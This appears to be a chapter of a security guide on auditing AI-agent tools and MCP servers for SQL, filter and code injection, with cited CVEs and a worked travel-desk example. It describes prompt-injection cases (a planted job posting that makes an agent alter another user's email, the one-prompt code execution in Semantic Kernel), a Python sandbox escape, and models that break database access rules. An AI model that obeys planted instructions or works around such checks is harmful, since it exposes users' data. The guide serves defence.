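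The auditor moves a parameter to the end of the queue only after testing its guard because, as Cui stresses, a guard's presence in the code doesn't show that it is complete or effective.

Privilege is usually the hardest part to determine from source code. AgentSecGraph recovered no explicit evidence of privilege for any of its 23,866 candidates, because permissions tend to depend on how a team deploys its software. So the auditor has to check database accounts, file permissions and network rules. Zhang and colleagues' scanner can help with some of this by checking for settings such as overly broad file access and administrator commands that need no password.

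Suppose all six of the travel desk's handlers run under a single service account, which can reach every customer's records and most of the server's files. Every parameter then gets the point for privilege. No one has tested any guards yet, so the full ranking is:

| Parameter | What interprets it | Grade | Effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `run_report.sql` | Database engine | Program text | 2 | 7 |
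| `save_export.format` | Converter's option parser | Expression | 2 | 6 |
| `search_bookings.filter` | Filter parser | Expression | 1 | 5 |
| `save_export.path` | File system, through the converter | Locator | 2 | 5 |
| `update_booking.customer_id` | Record lookup | Locator | 2 | 5 |
| `update_booking.booking_id` | Record lookup | Locator | 2 | 5 |
| `read_attachment.path` | File system | Locator | 1 | 4 |
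| `read_web_page.url` | Web client | Locator | 1 | 4 |
| `read_web_page.selector` | Page parser | Expression | 0 | 4 |
| `search_bookings.limit` | Database engine, as a number | Plain value | 1 | 3 |
| `search_bookings.text` | Search index, as ordinary words | Plain value | 0 | 2 |
| `update_booking.note` | Booking record, as stored text | Plain value | 0 | 2 |

`format` ranks second, though an auditor judging parameters by their names would probably have left it until last. It is also the easiest to fix, since two lines of code restrict it to a fixed set of values.

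The points only set the order of the work. They don't measure how severe a flaw is, so a total of 4 isn't twice as bad as a total of 2. They also depend on details of the tool. The selector gets 0 for effect because `read_web_page` only returns text, but a browser tool that clicked on the element the selector matched could change data and would get 2. A parameter with a low total can still be harmful. An instruction planted in `note` doesn't affect the database that stores it, but a model may read it weeks later.

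Privilege is often the quickest thing to change. If the agency gave `search_bookings` an account limited to records the current employee may see, each of its three parameters would score one point lower, and a malicious filter could expose much less data.

### Tools that are meant to run code

Some tools exist to run whatever they receive, and researchers disagree about whether this counts as a vulnerability. Ananto and colleagues compared their own system, ToFu, with VIPER-MCP on 273 servers. VIPER-MCP's static phase finds routes, which an agent then tries to exploit. VIPER-MCP reported 11 successful exploits, including four on servers where ToFu reported nothing. All four involved tools that run code or commands for the caller.

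One of these tools runs AppleScript, the scripting language of Apple's Mac computers. VIPER-MCP's agent used it to read a system file, and the model judging the results classified this as an exploit. ToFu ran the same tool successfully more than 2,000 times without raising an alert, because the tool's documentation describes the argument as code. Ananto and colleagues argue that a tool doing what it is supposed to do has not violated anything. Sun and colleagues apply the same principle in excluding tools designed to run commands from their study, so by their own definition the AppleScript result should not have counted.

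That settles how to classify the server's code, and reporting script execution as a bug would be of little use to the developer of a script runner. But the tool is still unsafe to give to an agent that reads strangers' email, because an attacker who can influence the script can read the file, whatever the documentation says. VIPER-MCP's result correctly describes that danger, even though the handler contains no mistake.

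An audit should therefore keep flaws in a handler separate from risks in how an agent uses it. The travel desk's `run_report` is supposed to run SQL, so making it reject SQL is not a possible fix. It still gets the highest total, because the grade and the points for effect and privilege do not depend on what the developer intended. The agency can restrict the database account's permissions, replace the tool with prepared reports, or take the tool away from the agent.

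### The dispute over MCP launch commands

A larger dispute of the same kind began in April 2026 over how MCP starts its servers. An application can run an MCP server on its own machine and communicate with it through standard input and output (STDIO). To start the server, the application runs a command with arguments, which it normally reads from a configuration file. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes this as "direct configuration-to-command execution" and identifies it as the root of more than 30 flaws that the company disclosed.

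The researchers first noticed the problem in GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent that let users configure their own MCP server. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, they found that any command entered there would run on the host, even if no MCP server started and the user received an error. Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads* reports the company's estimate that up to 200,000 installations could be vulnerable.

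Anthropic, which created MCP, replied that this was expected behaviour and not a valid vulnerability, because a user has to approve the change to the configuration file. ITPro reports that Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with STDIO, but left developers responsible for securing the code. Model Context Protocol's security policy likewise lists intentional behaviours that do not count as vulnerabilities. OX Security objected that tens of thousands of developers could not be expected to find and fix the problem one by one, and that the official libraries gave them no warning.

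Anthropic has the better argument about the library itself. The library starts the program that the application names, and it has no general way to distinguish a legitimate server from a malicious command. But Anthropic's reply about user approval does not cover applications like GPT Researcher, which connected an untrusted source to a sink by letting a remote user supply the command through an ordinary setting. OX Security's point about warnings is also fair, since a developer could easily overlook that a setting for adding a server contains program text.

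Launch commands normally come from configuration, not from the model, so the inventory should list them as server-supplied values and note who can edit them. An agent can still change them if one of its tools can write to the configuration. For example, if `save_export` accepts any path, it might overwrite the file that lists the travel desk's MCP servers, and the application could run an attacker's command the next time it starts. The auditor should check whether the service account can write to that file, and remove the permission if it can.

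## Query strings sent to databases

A query string here means text in a database language, not part of a URL. The travel desk's highest-ranked parameter is `run_report.sql`, because the model writes a whole query and the database runs it. Most database tools give the model less freedom. Some take a single value from it, such as a booking number, and insert that value into a query that a developer wrote. Others let it choose part of the query's structure, such as the table to read or the column to sort by. The auditor has to find out which design a handler uses, because each one needs a different guard.

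### One value in a fixed query

Suppose the handler of `update_booking` starts by looking up the booking. A developer could write the lookup in two ways:

```python
# Concatenated: the value becomes part of the query text
db.fetch("SELECT * FROM bookings WHERE id = '" + booking_id + "'")

# Parameterised: the query text and the value stay separate
db.fetch("SELECT * FROM bookings WHERE id = $1", booking_id)
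```

When a tool builds a query by concatenation, the database receives one string and uses the quotation marks to tell where the value ends. If the value contains a quotation mark, the database may treat the rest of the value as SQL.

The parameterised version avoids this by sending the value after the query text. *Message Flow*, a chapter in the manual for the open-source database PostgreSQL, describes the steps. The client sends a Parse message containing the query text, with `$1` as a placeholder. The database parses the text and creates a prepared statement. The client then supplies the value in a separate Bind message and runs the query with an Execute message. Because the database has already parsed the query when the value arrives, it treats a booking number containing SQL as ordinary data, which matches no row.

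The auditor should look for two exceptions. Some client libraries accept placeholders but insert the escaped value into the query text and send a single string, so the protection depends on how well they escape values. A query may also pass a bound value to a function stored in the database, which then builds a second query by concatenation. PostgreSQL's *Basic Statements* recommends placeholders inside such functions too, and the auditor has to trace the value into them.

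Binding does not restrict which value the model chooses. Another customer's booking number is still a valid value, and in a pattern search a single percent sign matches every row. A handler can also bind `limit`, but it needs to enforce a maximum.

### Table names, columns and sort orders

A placeholder cannot stand for a table or column, because the database must identify the tables and columns in a query before it can check the query or plan how to run it. According to PostgreSQL's documentation, substitution can insert data values but cannot change which objects a command refers to. If a developer tries to bind a sort column, the query may run without an error but sort every row by the same constant, which leaves the order unchanged.

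The name therefore has to go into the query as text. PostgreSQL has functions that quote a name so that it cannot turn into other SQL, but quoting doesn't help if the model picks a table it shouldn't read, since `salaries` is a perfectly valid name. Nor does it help with a sort direction, which is a keyword. The handler should look up the model's choice in an allowlist and insert its own text. If `search_bookings` had a `sort_by` parameter, the code could look like this:

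```python
SORT_COLUMNS = {"departure": "departure_date", "customer": "customer_name"}

column = SORT_COLUMNS[sort_by]    # any other value raises an error
query = "SELECT * FROM bookings WHERE status = $1 ORDER BY " + column
```

A scanner may flag the last line as concatenation, but none of the model's text reaches the query.

mysql-mcp-server, which connects agents to MySQL databases, had no such check. MCP servers can offer resources as well as tools, and a client reads a resource by requesting its address. In this server, the address contained a table name. BlackBird_BB (2026), in *designcomputer mysql_mcp_server 0.2.2 SQL Injection*, reported that the function `read_resource` took the table name from the address and pasted it into a query for the table's first 100 rows. Any SQL in the name ran with the full privileges of the database connection, which typically logs in as root, MySQL's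 administrator account. An outsider could control the address through prompt injection, among other ways.

According to NVD's *CVE-2026-11529 Detail*, an entry in the US vulnerability database, upgrading to version 0.3.0 resolves the flaw. An auditor who listed only tools would have missed it, so the inventory should also include resource addresses that the model can influence. The official severity scores are little help in ranking the flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-11529* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists 2.1 (low) under the newest version of the scoring system and 6.3 (medium) under the previous one. A team whose server connects as root should rate the flaw as more serious than either score.

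### The database name in Apache Doris

The MCP server for Apache Doris, an analytics database, had more safeguards, but they did not cover one parameter. Akamai, an internet security company, found that the server authenticated each user, assigned a clearance level and validated queries before running them. Its query function took five parameters: the query, a database name, a catalogue name, a row limit and a timeout.

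The server put the database name in front of the query to build the final SQL string, but never checked that name. The SQL validator examined only the first portion of the query. An attacker could therefore put additional SQL statements in the database name. Akamai concluded that anyone with access to a connected client could run arbitrary commands on the Doris instance.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66335* (2026) gives the flaw a medium score of 5.3 and lists 0.6.1 as the first unaffected version. The same version fixed a related flaw, which Kirs announced in June in *CVE-2025-66336* (2026). In that flaw, the server inserted a database name directly into a metadata query and ran the query without the caller's authorisation context. A tester who concentrated on the parameter called `query` could easily have missed both flaws, which is why an auditor should trace a parameter to every query that uses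 it.

### When the model writes the whole query

Binding can't protect a tool like `run_report`, because the entire argument is program text. Developers of early applications often tried to restrict such queries by instructing the model.

Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023), in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, tested attacks on a job-board chatbot built with LangChain and GPT-3.5, whose database connection had unrestricted permissions. With the default prompt, the chatbot changed or dumped tables on request in all 30 trials of each attack. The researchers then told the model never to modify data and never to show one user's records to another, but differently worded requests got past both rules in every trial. They also planted instructions in a job posting. When another user asked about jobs, the agent version of the chatbot read the posting and changed a third person's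 email address.

That last attack already failed on GPT-4, and the success rates are now mainly of historical interest. The comparison of defences is more useful, because the strongest ones didn't depend on the model:

| Defence | What it stopped | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A database role that can only read | Every attack that changed the database | Still allows the role to read other users' records |
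| A program that rewrites each query to cover only the current user's rows | Both attacks that read other users' records | About 2 milliseconds per query |
| Loading the user's own data into the prompt in advance | Both attacks that read other users' records | Impractical for large amounts of data |
| A second model that inspects query results | Both attacks planted in stored text | About 0.4 seconds, and an attacker may fool it too |

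Park, in *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV*, got past table restrictions in a test agent's prompts in a similar way.

Models also break access rules when nobody is attacking them. Fei and Yang (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, told models which tables, columns and operations a user's role allowed, then gave them ordinary questions. In their notation, a policy Π is a set of permitted combinations of table, column and operation. A query Y complies if Perm(Y) ⊆ Π, meaning that the policy contains every combination the query needs. A violation is a query that breaks the policy, or any query written in reply to a question the model should have refused. The table gives violations as a share of all cases on three sets of questions, with the hardest on the right:

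| Model | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6% | 10.5% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning version | 2.1% | 8.8% | 26.8% |
| Snowflake-R1-7B, a small model specialised in SQL | 48.7% | 65.1% | 82.0% |

The latest models would probably do better, since even GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are now several releases old. But violations rose with the number of tables a query had to join, and many employees need the most help with complicated joins. Fei and Yang want the database to keep enforcing the rules. They measure the model's compliance because when the database rejects a query, it prevents a leak but leaves the employee without an answer.

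*Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes a decoder that applies access rules as the model generates each query. The rules depend on how a query uses a column, so a policy at the travel desk might let a query count passport numbers but not display them. The decoder could reduce the number of rejected queries, but it can't replace database permissions, because anyone who sends SQL directly to the server bypasses it.

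### A read-only server that could write

Anthropic's reference MCP server for PostgreSQL was meant to let agents read a database without changing it, but it accepted any SQL. For each call, the handler took a connection from a shared pool, began a read-only transaction, ran the model's query and rolled the transaction back. A transaction is a group of statements that the database completes or undoes together, and PostgreSQL refuses most changes inside a read-only transaction.

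Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) explains how this failed. The handler used a client function that accepts several statements in one string, so an attacker could end the read-only transaction with the first statement and change or delete data with the next. PostgreSQL starts a new transaction for any statements that follow, and the new transaction did not inherit the read-only setting. The handler's rollback could not undo the changes because they had already been committed.

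Connecting with a restricted database user would have blocked the unauthorised changes, and Datadog Security Labs recommend it in any case. But it would not have isolated callers from each other, because calls shared connections. A setting changed in one call stayed in force for later calls until the connection had been idle for ten seconds. For example, an attacker could set the query time limit to one millisecond and make other users' queries fail.

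Datadog's patch dealt with both problems by sending the query as a prepared statement and closing the connection after every call. The model still writes the entire query, so the patch binds no values. The prepared statement helps only because PostgreSQL rejects a Parse message that contains more than one statement.

An independent researcher had reported the flaw on November 27, 2024, eight days after the server's first release. Datadog reported it again in April 2025 and supplied the patch. Zed Industries, which maintained its own version, released the fix on April 9. Anthropic fixed the code in its repository on May 29 and archived the server the same day, but left the published packages unpatched. In August 2025, after Anthropic had deprecated the server, people were still downloading the vulnerable npm package about 21,000 times a week and the Docker image about 1,000 times a week. An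 auditor should check the installed version, because a fix in the repository may never have reached it.

### Why checking the query text is weak

Other servers inspect a query's text before running it. StarTree's MCP server for Apache Pinot, another analytics database, only checked that the text began with `SELECT`. A `SELECT` query can read any table the connection can reach, and in many databases it can also call functions with side effects. A stricter validator would have to interpret comments, quotation marks and functions exactly as the database does, and an attacker could exploit any difference. A text check can still catch honest mistakes, but the database's permissions should be strict enough that safety doesn't depend on it.

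Akamai found the Pinot flaw and the first Doris flaw while reviewing about 300 official MCP servers with an automated, AI-supported tool. It looked at how they handled authentication, permissions and commands sent to the systems behind them. It described vulnerabilities in three projects, whose developers responded very differently:

| Server | What was wrong | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Apache Doris | Unchecked database name, and a validator that read only part of the query | Apache issued a patch 33 days after Akamai made contact |
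| Apache Pinot | No authentication over HTTP, and a check only for `SELECT` | StarTree added optional authentication after two weeks but left the SQL injection in the code |
| Alibaba RDS | Anyone who could reach the server could search descriptions of database tables without logging in | Alibaba decided after eight days not to fix it |

The Pinot flaw received the maximum severity score of 10, largely because anyone who could reach the server could exploit it. Alibaba's flaw is an access problem and doesn't involve SQL injection. Akamai told the CERT Coordination Center, which coordinates vulnerability disclosure, about the company's refusal. Akamai considers the three servers representative of a broader problem, but these cases don't establish a failure rate for the rest of the 300.

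### Limits that the database enforces

If a tool must accept free SQL, the main protection is a least-privilege role, a database account with only the permissions that the tool needs. Row-level security can then restrict which rows that account may see. Suppose each of the travel agency's offices has its own role, and the `office` column holds the role's name. In PostgreSQL, the setup for one office would look like this:

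```sql
CREATE ROLE north_office LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON bookings TO north_office;

ALTER TABLE bookings ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY own_office ON bookings
  FOR SELECT USING (office = current_user);
```

The role can read `bookings` but not change it. The policy applies to every query on the table, so a request for all bookings returns only those of the north office. The policy does the same job as Pedro and colleagues' query rewriter, without a separate parser that could misread the SQL.

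According to PostgreSQL's documentation, superusers and roles with the `BYPASSRLS` attribute always bypass these policies. A table's owner normally does too, but can choose to be subject to them. If the travel desk's service account created the tables, it would see every row despite the policy. The auditor should therefore log in with the tool's own account and try to read another office's booking.

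The policy must not depend on anything the query can change. Many applications keep the user's identity in a session variable that the policy reads. This is reasonable if developers wrote all the queries, but an agent that writes its own SQL can change the variable. The example uses `current_user` instead, and the handler has to log in directly as `north_office`. If it logged in as a more powerful account and then switched roles, the query could switch back.

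A read-only default for the session has the same weakness, so withholding write permissions is more reliable. According to postgresqlco.nf's *default_transaction_read_only*, the default is not really a security setting, because anyone can revoke it in their own session. Read-only transactions also allow changes to temporary tables and do not prevent all writes to disk, according to PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION*.

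A view, a stored query that users can read like a table, can hide columns such as passport numbers. The role then needs permission to read the view but not the table behind it. By default, a PostgreSQL view reads its tables with its owner's permissions, so it may expose rows that row-level security would hide from the caller. To prevent this, the view needs its own condition on `office` or an owner who is subject to the policy.

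The handler should also send one statement per call, as in Datadog's patch, and limit how many rows each statement can return and how long it can run. PostgreSQL's Execute message can specify a maximum number of rows, whatever the query text contains. This reduces the load on the application but does not keep data secret, because a query can combine a whole table into a single row. The database can cancel slow statements, but free-form SQL may be able to change the timeout for later calls, so the handler should also enforce its own deadline and close the connection afterwards.

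### Graph, document and search databases

Auditors can apply the same test to other query languages by checking whether the handler sends values separately from the query text, whether the model can choose names or operators, and what the account could do if the model wrote the whole query.

Cypher, a language for graph databases, supports bound values much as SQL does. But developers often insert the labels that identify types of record into the query as text, and those labels must be checked against an allowlist. MongoDB, a document database, takes its queries as structured objects, so there may be no string for a hostile value to break out of. But a handler meant to take a booking number could receive an object containing an operator, which could match every record. Checking that the value is a string prevents this.

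In Elasticsearch, a search engine, the choice of query type matters most. A `match` query searches for the words in the model's text, while a `query_string` query parses the text for field names, wildcards and operators. Filters that retrieval frameworks build from a model's output need checking just as carefully.

### Replacing free SQL at the travel desk

The safest repair for `run_report` is to stop accepting SQL. The agency writes the queries its staff need most and gives each one a name, and the model chooses from the list:

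```python
REPORTS = {
    "departures_next_7_days":
        "SELECT customer, departure FROM departures_7_days WHERE office = $1",
    "cancellations_this_month":
        "SELECT customer, cancelled_on FROM month_cancellations WHERE office = $1",
    "unpaid_balances":
        "SELECT customer, balance FROM unpaid WHERE office = $1",
}

@tool
def run_report(report):
    query = REPORTS[report]    # any other name raises an error
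    return db.fetch(query, session.office)
```

The tool still has one model-controlled parameter, now called `report`. The server supplies the office, and the handler binds it. A hostile value can at most select a different report that the employee could have requested anyway. The parameter's grade falls from program text to fixed choice, and its total falls from 7 to 1. The remaining point is for the service account's privileges, and creating a role for each office would remove it.

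With predefined queries, analysts can't ask questions that nobody anticipated. For example, an employee might be unable to ask which customers cancelled in March and rebooked within a month, even though the database holds the answer. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025), a paper on controlling how data flows through agents, objects to predefined queries because developers have to predict all the data that future tasks will need. It argues that agents should ideally be able to run arbitrary queries without exposing themselves to malicious text.

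The loss is worth accepting for a travel desk that reads strangers' email. Most requests are probably routine, and the agency can log the ones that no report covers and add reports for the common ones. A report that needs a date can have a date parameter, which the handler binds. Analysts who need free-form SQL can use an ordinary database client under their own accounts. If they want an agent to write the queries, the agency can set up a separate agent with a restricted role and no access to email. That agent's view of the bookings should leave out the `note` column, because employees copy customers' text into it.

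## Filters in record and document search

The travel desk's `search_bookings` tool gives the model less freedom than `run_report` did. The model writes only a condition, such as a range of departure dates, and the handler supplies the rest of the query. But software still has to parse that condition, and in many search tools the condition also determines whose records the caller can see.

### What a filter does

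Many agents search documents with a vector store, a database that finds records by similarity of meaning. When an application adds a document, a model converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The application converts each search request the same way, and the store returns the records whose embeddings are closest to the request's.

Similarity search is poorly suited to applying exact conditions. A search for quiet hotels in Paris might return a quiet hotel in Lyon because their descriptions are similar. Developers therefore attach metadata, such as a city or price, to each record and use a metadata filter to keep only the records that meet the conditions. In a hotel search that Microsoft built with Semantic Kernel, the filter runs first, and the similarity search covers only the remaining records.

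Each condition in a filter has a field name (often called the key), an operator and a value. In `city = 'Paris'`, these are `city`, `=` and `Paris`. Some tools let the model set only the value, while others let it set all three. As with SQL, a handler can often bind the value, but it should check field names and operators against an allowlist.

### A city name that ran as Python

Microsoft's hotel search contained the second of the two flaws it fixed in Semantic Kernel, CVE-2026-26030. The tool, `search_hotels`, let the model set a city. An auditor reading the schema would probably have graded `city` as a plain value. The framework's default filter, however, inserted the city into a line of Python and ran the result. In simplified form:

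```python
matches = eval("lambda hotel: hotel.city == '" + city + "'")
```

A lambda is a small unnamed function, and `eval` runs text as Python code. If the city is Paris, the function compares each hotel's city with Paris. But a `city` value containing a quotation mark could end the string early, and Python would treat the rest as code. Microsoft needed only one prompt to start the calculator program on the machine running the agent.

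The flaw affected agents whose search plugin used the in-memory vector store with its default filter. An attacker also needed a way to influence the agent's input, such as a prompt injection.

The framework's developers had foreseen the danger and added three protections. A validator first parsed the filter into an abstract syntax tree, which represents each part of an expression as a node. The tree for the Paris filter looks roughly like this:

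```text
Lambda (hotel)
└── Comparison (==)
    ├── Attribute: hotel.city
    └── Constant: 'Paris'
```

The validator accepted only a lambda, which ruled out import statements and class definitions. It then searched the lambda's syntax tree for blocklisted names, such as those of functions that run code or open files. Finally, the framework ran the lambda with Python's built-in functions removed.

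None of these checks stopped Microsoft's attack. The body of a lambda can be any expression, so a valid lambda can contain hostile code. The blocklist lacked several names that the attack used. It also checked only plain names and attributes written with a dot, so code could have reached a blocked name through square brackets, although this attack didn't need to.

Removing the built-in functions failed because of how Python organises objects. Every value is an object with a reference to its class, and every class has a reference to its parent. These references lead from any value, even an empty tuple, to a single root class. The root class can list its subclasses, which include many of the classes loaded in the running program. One of them is the class Python uses to import built-in modules. Code that reaches it can load a module that runs operating-system commands, without calling a built-in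 function by name.

### Allowing syntax instead of blocking names

Microsoft describes a fix with four layers:

| Layer | Effect |
|---|---|
| Allowlist of node types | Permits comparisons, boolean logic, arithmetic, literal values and similar safe constructs |
| Allowlist of function calls | Permits only functions known to be safe |
| Blocklist of attributes | Rejects attributes that lead from an object to its class and related classes |
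| Restriction on names | Permits only the lambda's own parameter, such as `hotel` |

The two allowlists are the most important change because they only have to include what a filter needs, which for most searches is a handful of node types. A blocklist would have to include every dangerous route through the language and its libraries, and one omission can be enough for an attacker. If a new version of Python adds another kind of expression, the validator rejects it until a developer permits it.

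An allowlist of node types is still too coarse on its own. Reading `hotel.city` and taking the first step from an object to its class are both attribute accesses, so the fix also needs the blocklist of attributes. A stricter validator could permit only the collection's field names, which the developer knows in advance.

Another approach is to avoid `eval` altogether. IPython, an interactive Python shell, has an evaluator that works through the syntax tree node by node under a chosen policy, and uses ordinary `eval` only under the setting named "dangerous". The hotel search needed even less, because a fixed function could have done the comparison:

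```python
def matches(hotel):
    return hotel.city == city
```

Here `city` remains a value no matter what it contains. Semantic Kernel's later code still builds a lambda as text, but it first formats the value as a Python literal. Morph mirrors this code.

Microsoft gives 1.39.4 as the first fixed version of the Python package, but the four layers may not all be in that release. GitLab's February advisory, *CVE-2026-26030* (2026), links to a change that blocks dangerous attribute names. Miggo, a security company that examined the patch, also found a new blocklist of attributes. Morph's copy of the commit history shows a further "refinement" of the filter on March 12, the day before the developers prepared version 1.41.0. An auditor should therefore check the installed code for the allowlists rather than rely on the version number alone. As a workaround, GitLab suggests avoiding the in-memory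 store in production.

### Field names

Filter flaws in other frameworks often involve the field name, even where the developers had protected the value. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, can save an agent's state as checkpoints in a SQLite database. According to OSV's *GHSA-9rwj-6rc7-p77c* (2025), the checkpoint search function bound the values in a filter but inserted the field names directly into the SQL. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1529* (2026) describes a similar mistake in LangGraph's SQLite document store, where the code escaped the value but didn't check the field name. An auditor who sees a placeholder in such a query could easily conclude, wrongly, that the query is safe.

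Both flaws affect only applications that take field names from untrusted sources. OSV's checkpoint advisory adds that users who can choose any field name probably already have legitimate access to the database, so the flaw may not give them new privileges. That is plausible for an internal administration page, but much less so for an agent that reads email, because a stranger could influence the model's choice of field without having that access.

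Two flaws in Spring AI, a Java framework, show how much the effect of a hostile field name depends on what interprets it. Spring's *SpEL Injection via Unescaped Filter Key in SimpleVectorStore* (2026) reports that such a name could run arbitrary code, because SpEL is an expression language that can call Java methods. The flaw closely resembles the one in Semantic Kernel, where a simple store also used a general-purpose evaluator to apply its filters.

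The other flaw was in the connector for Neo4j, a graph database. The connector placed the field name between backticks, but Spring's *CVE-2026-22743* (2026) explains that the connector removed only double quotation marks from the name. A name containing a backtick could therefore change the query.

### Operators

LangGraph's SQLite store also had a flaw in how it handled comparison operators such as "equal to" and "greater than". GitLab's *CVE-2025-8709* (2025) attributes the flaw to direct string concatenation, which let an attacker inject SQL and read every document in the store.

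In MongoDB's structured queries, operators are keys that begin with a dollar sign. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Langgraph-Store-Mongodb package* describes two LangGraph libraries that accepted such keys in a caller's filter, which could expose data across tenants (customers or organisations that share a system).

The JavaScript version of LangGraph's MongoDB connector didn't check that the identifiers of a conversation and its checkpoints were strings. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-48121 Detail*, an attacker could replace an identifier with an object containing a query operator and retrieve other tenants' checkpoints.

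### Values

Escaping a value works only if the escaping follows the rules of the language that will parse the result. Spring's *CVE-2026-22729* (2026) describes a converter that put values into JSONPath, a query language for JSON data, without escaping quotation marks or logical operators. Logged-in users could change the filter's logic and read documents it was supposed to hide from them.

LangChain4j, a Java library for building applications on language models, escaped quotation marks in the values it sent to the database MariaDB, but not backslashes, which MariaDB also treats as special characters by default. According to OSV's *GHSA-2mfg-cc43-9pcj* (2026), some values could therefore break out of their string. The library also inserted field names without adequate escaping for MariaDB and for pgvector, which adds vector search to PostgreSQL.

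OSV's LangChain4j advisory lists filters generated by a language model as an example of exposure. Many other advisories refer more generally to input from users or callers, so the auditor has to check whether a tool lets the model set the vulnerable part.

A filter can also select records for deletion. In LangChain4j, the same flaw could delete arbitrary rows, because the library's bulk-removal function used the same filters as its search function. Spring's *CVE-2026-41705* (2026) describes a related problem in the connector for the vector database Milvus. The connector built a deletion filter from document IDs without sanitising them. An auditor should give a filter 2 points for effect if any tool passes it to a delete operation.

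Other advisories give less detail. NVD's *CVE-2025-1793 Detail* reports SQL injection in several of LlamaIndex's vector-store connectors but doesn't specify which part of a query was at fault. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-1793* (2025) lists the range of affected versions. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-27022* (2026) attributes a flaw in LangGraph's Redis connector to unescaped field names and values, and Spring's *CVE-2026-40967* (2026) gives the same cause for a flaw in several of Spring AI's filter converters.

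Auditors can compare the installed versions with these:

| Software | Part at fault | First fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| Spring AI, JSONPath filters | Value | 1.0.4 and 1.1.3 |
| Spring AI, SimpleVectorStore | Field name | 1.0.5 and 1.1.4 |
| Spring AI, several filter converters | Field name and value | 1.0.6 and 1.1.5 |
| Spring AI, Milvus deletion | Document ID | 1.0.7 and 1.1.6 |
| LangGraph, SQLite document store | Field name | 2.0.11 |
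| LangGraph, SQLite checkpoints | Field name | 3.0.1 |
| LangGraph for JavaScript, Redis | Field name and value | 1.0.2 |
| LangChain4j, MariaDB and pgvector | Field name, and value in MariaDB | 1.16.3-beta26 |
| LlamaIndex, several connectors | Not specified | 0.12.28 |

Spring published the four Spring AI advisories in the table within eight weeks and fixed one flaw in each of four consecutive patch releases. A team that upgraded only after the first advisory would still have had the other three flaws.

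### When the filter also controls access

Many of these flaws are serious because developers use metadata filters to keep customers' data separate. Microsoft's *Security Filters*, a guide to its Kernel Memory software, recommends labelling each document with a user ID and filtering by it. The alternative, a separate index for each user, can be expensive with some storage engines. Adobe's *Refine search and manage stored data* also describes metadata as the usual way to divide an index by tenant, language or document type.

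The server then has to combine its own condition with the model's, and it can get this wrong even if every value is harmless. Suppose a store holds 1,000 records, of which 40 belong to tenant 7, and every record has a rating above 0. The server adds `tenant = 7 AND` in front of a filter that the model wrote:

`tenant = 7 AND city = Paris OR rating > 0`

Query languages normally apply AND before OR, much as arithmetic applies multiplication before addition. The position of the brackets therefore changes the result:

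| How the parser groups the conditions | Records returned |
|---|---|
| `(tenant = 7 AND city = Paris) OR rating > 0` | 1,000 |
| `tenant = 7 AND (city = Paris OR rating > 0)` | 40 |

Without brackets, the parser uses the first grouping. Every record has a rating above 0, so the search returns the whole store, including the 960 records of other tenants. Escaping would not have prevented this, because no value broke out of a string. A model could produce this filter by accident if an employee asked for hotels that are in Paris or have a rating.

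Putting brackets around the model's text fixes this example, but a hostile filter could contain a closing bracket. The server should parse the model's filter separately and reject it if it isn't a complete, valid expression. It can then build a new AND node in the syntax tree, with the tenant condition on one side and the parsed filter on the other. If T is the set of the tenant's records and M is the set that the model's filter matches, the search returns T ∩ M, which never includes a record outside T, whatever the model wrote.

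If filters are dictionaries and the server merges the model's filter into its own, a `tenant` key from the model may overwrite the server's value. The server should keep the two filters as separate conditions and require every result to match both.

The tenant condition also has to match exactly. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Langgraph-Checkpoint-Sqlite package* describes LangGraph stores that matched tenants by the first characters of their names, so a search limited to one tenant could also return records from another whose name began with the same letters. At the travel desk, a search for the office `north` might return bookings from `northeast`.

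A correct tenant condition limits which records a search returns, but the model's filter can still reveal hidden fields in those records. For example, an employee may be allowed to see a booking but not the passport number stored with it. If the filter accepts the passport field, the employee could work out the number by trying different conditions and noting which ones return the booking. The list of permitted filter fields should contain only fields the user is allowed to read. Where the database supports row-level security, it should also enforce the tenant boundary.

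### A list of conditions for the travel desk

The travel agency can replace the `filter` string with a list of conditions. Each condition has a field, an operator and a value, and the handler accepts only these combinations:

| Field | Operators | Value |
|---|---|---|
| `departure` | `=`, `<`, `<=`, `>`, `>=` | A date |
| `destination` | `=` | Text of up to 60 characters |
| `status` | `=` | `booked` or `cancelled` |
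| `travellers` | `=`, `<`, `<=`, `>`, `>=` | A whole number |

To find next week's departures, the model now sends:

```json
"filter": [
  {"field": "departure", "operator": ">=", "value": "2026-12-07"},
  {"field": "departure", "operator": "<=", "value": "2026-12-13"}
]
```

The handler keeps the table of fields in `FIELDS`, together with each field's column name and a function that checks and converts its value. It builds the database condition as follows:

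```python
def build_filter(conditions, office):
    clauses = ["office = $1"]
    values = [office]
    for c in conditions:
        field = FIELDS[c["field"]]                 # unknown field: error
        if c["operator"] not in field.operators:
            raise ValueError("Unsupported operator")
        values.append(field.convert(c["value"]))   # wrong type: error
        clauses.append(f"{field.column} {c['operator']} ${len(values)}")
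    return " AND ".join(clauses), values
```

The server supplies `office` from the employee's session. The column name comes from the developer's table, the operator must match an entry in that table, and the database receives every value separately from the query text. Because the handler joins all the conditions with AND, the model cannot write an OR that bypasses the office condition.

The inventory now needs three rows for `filter`. The field and the operator are fixed choices, and the value is a plain value. The parameter's grade therefore falls from expression to plain value. A hostile filter can only select bookings that the employee may already see, so its effect falls to 0. The total drops from 5 to 2, including the point for the service account's privileges.

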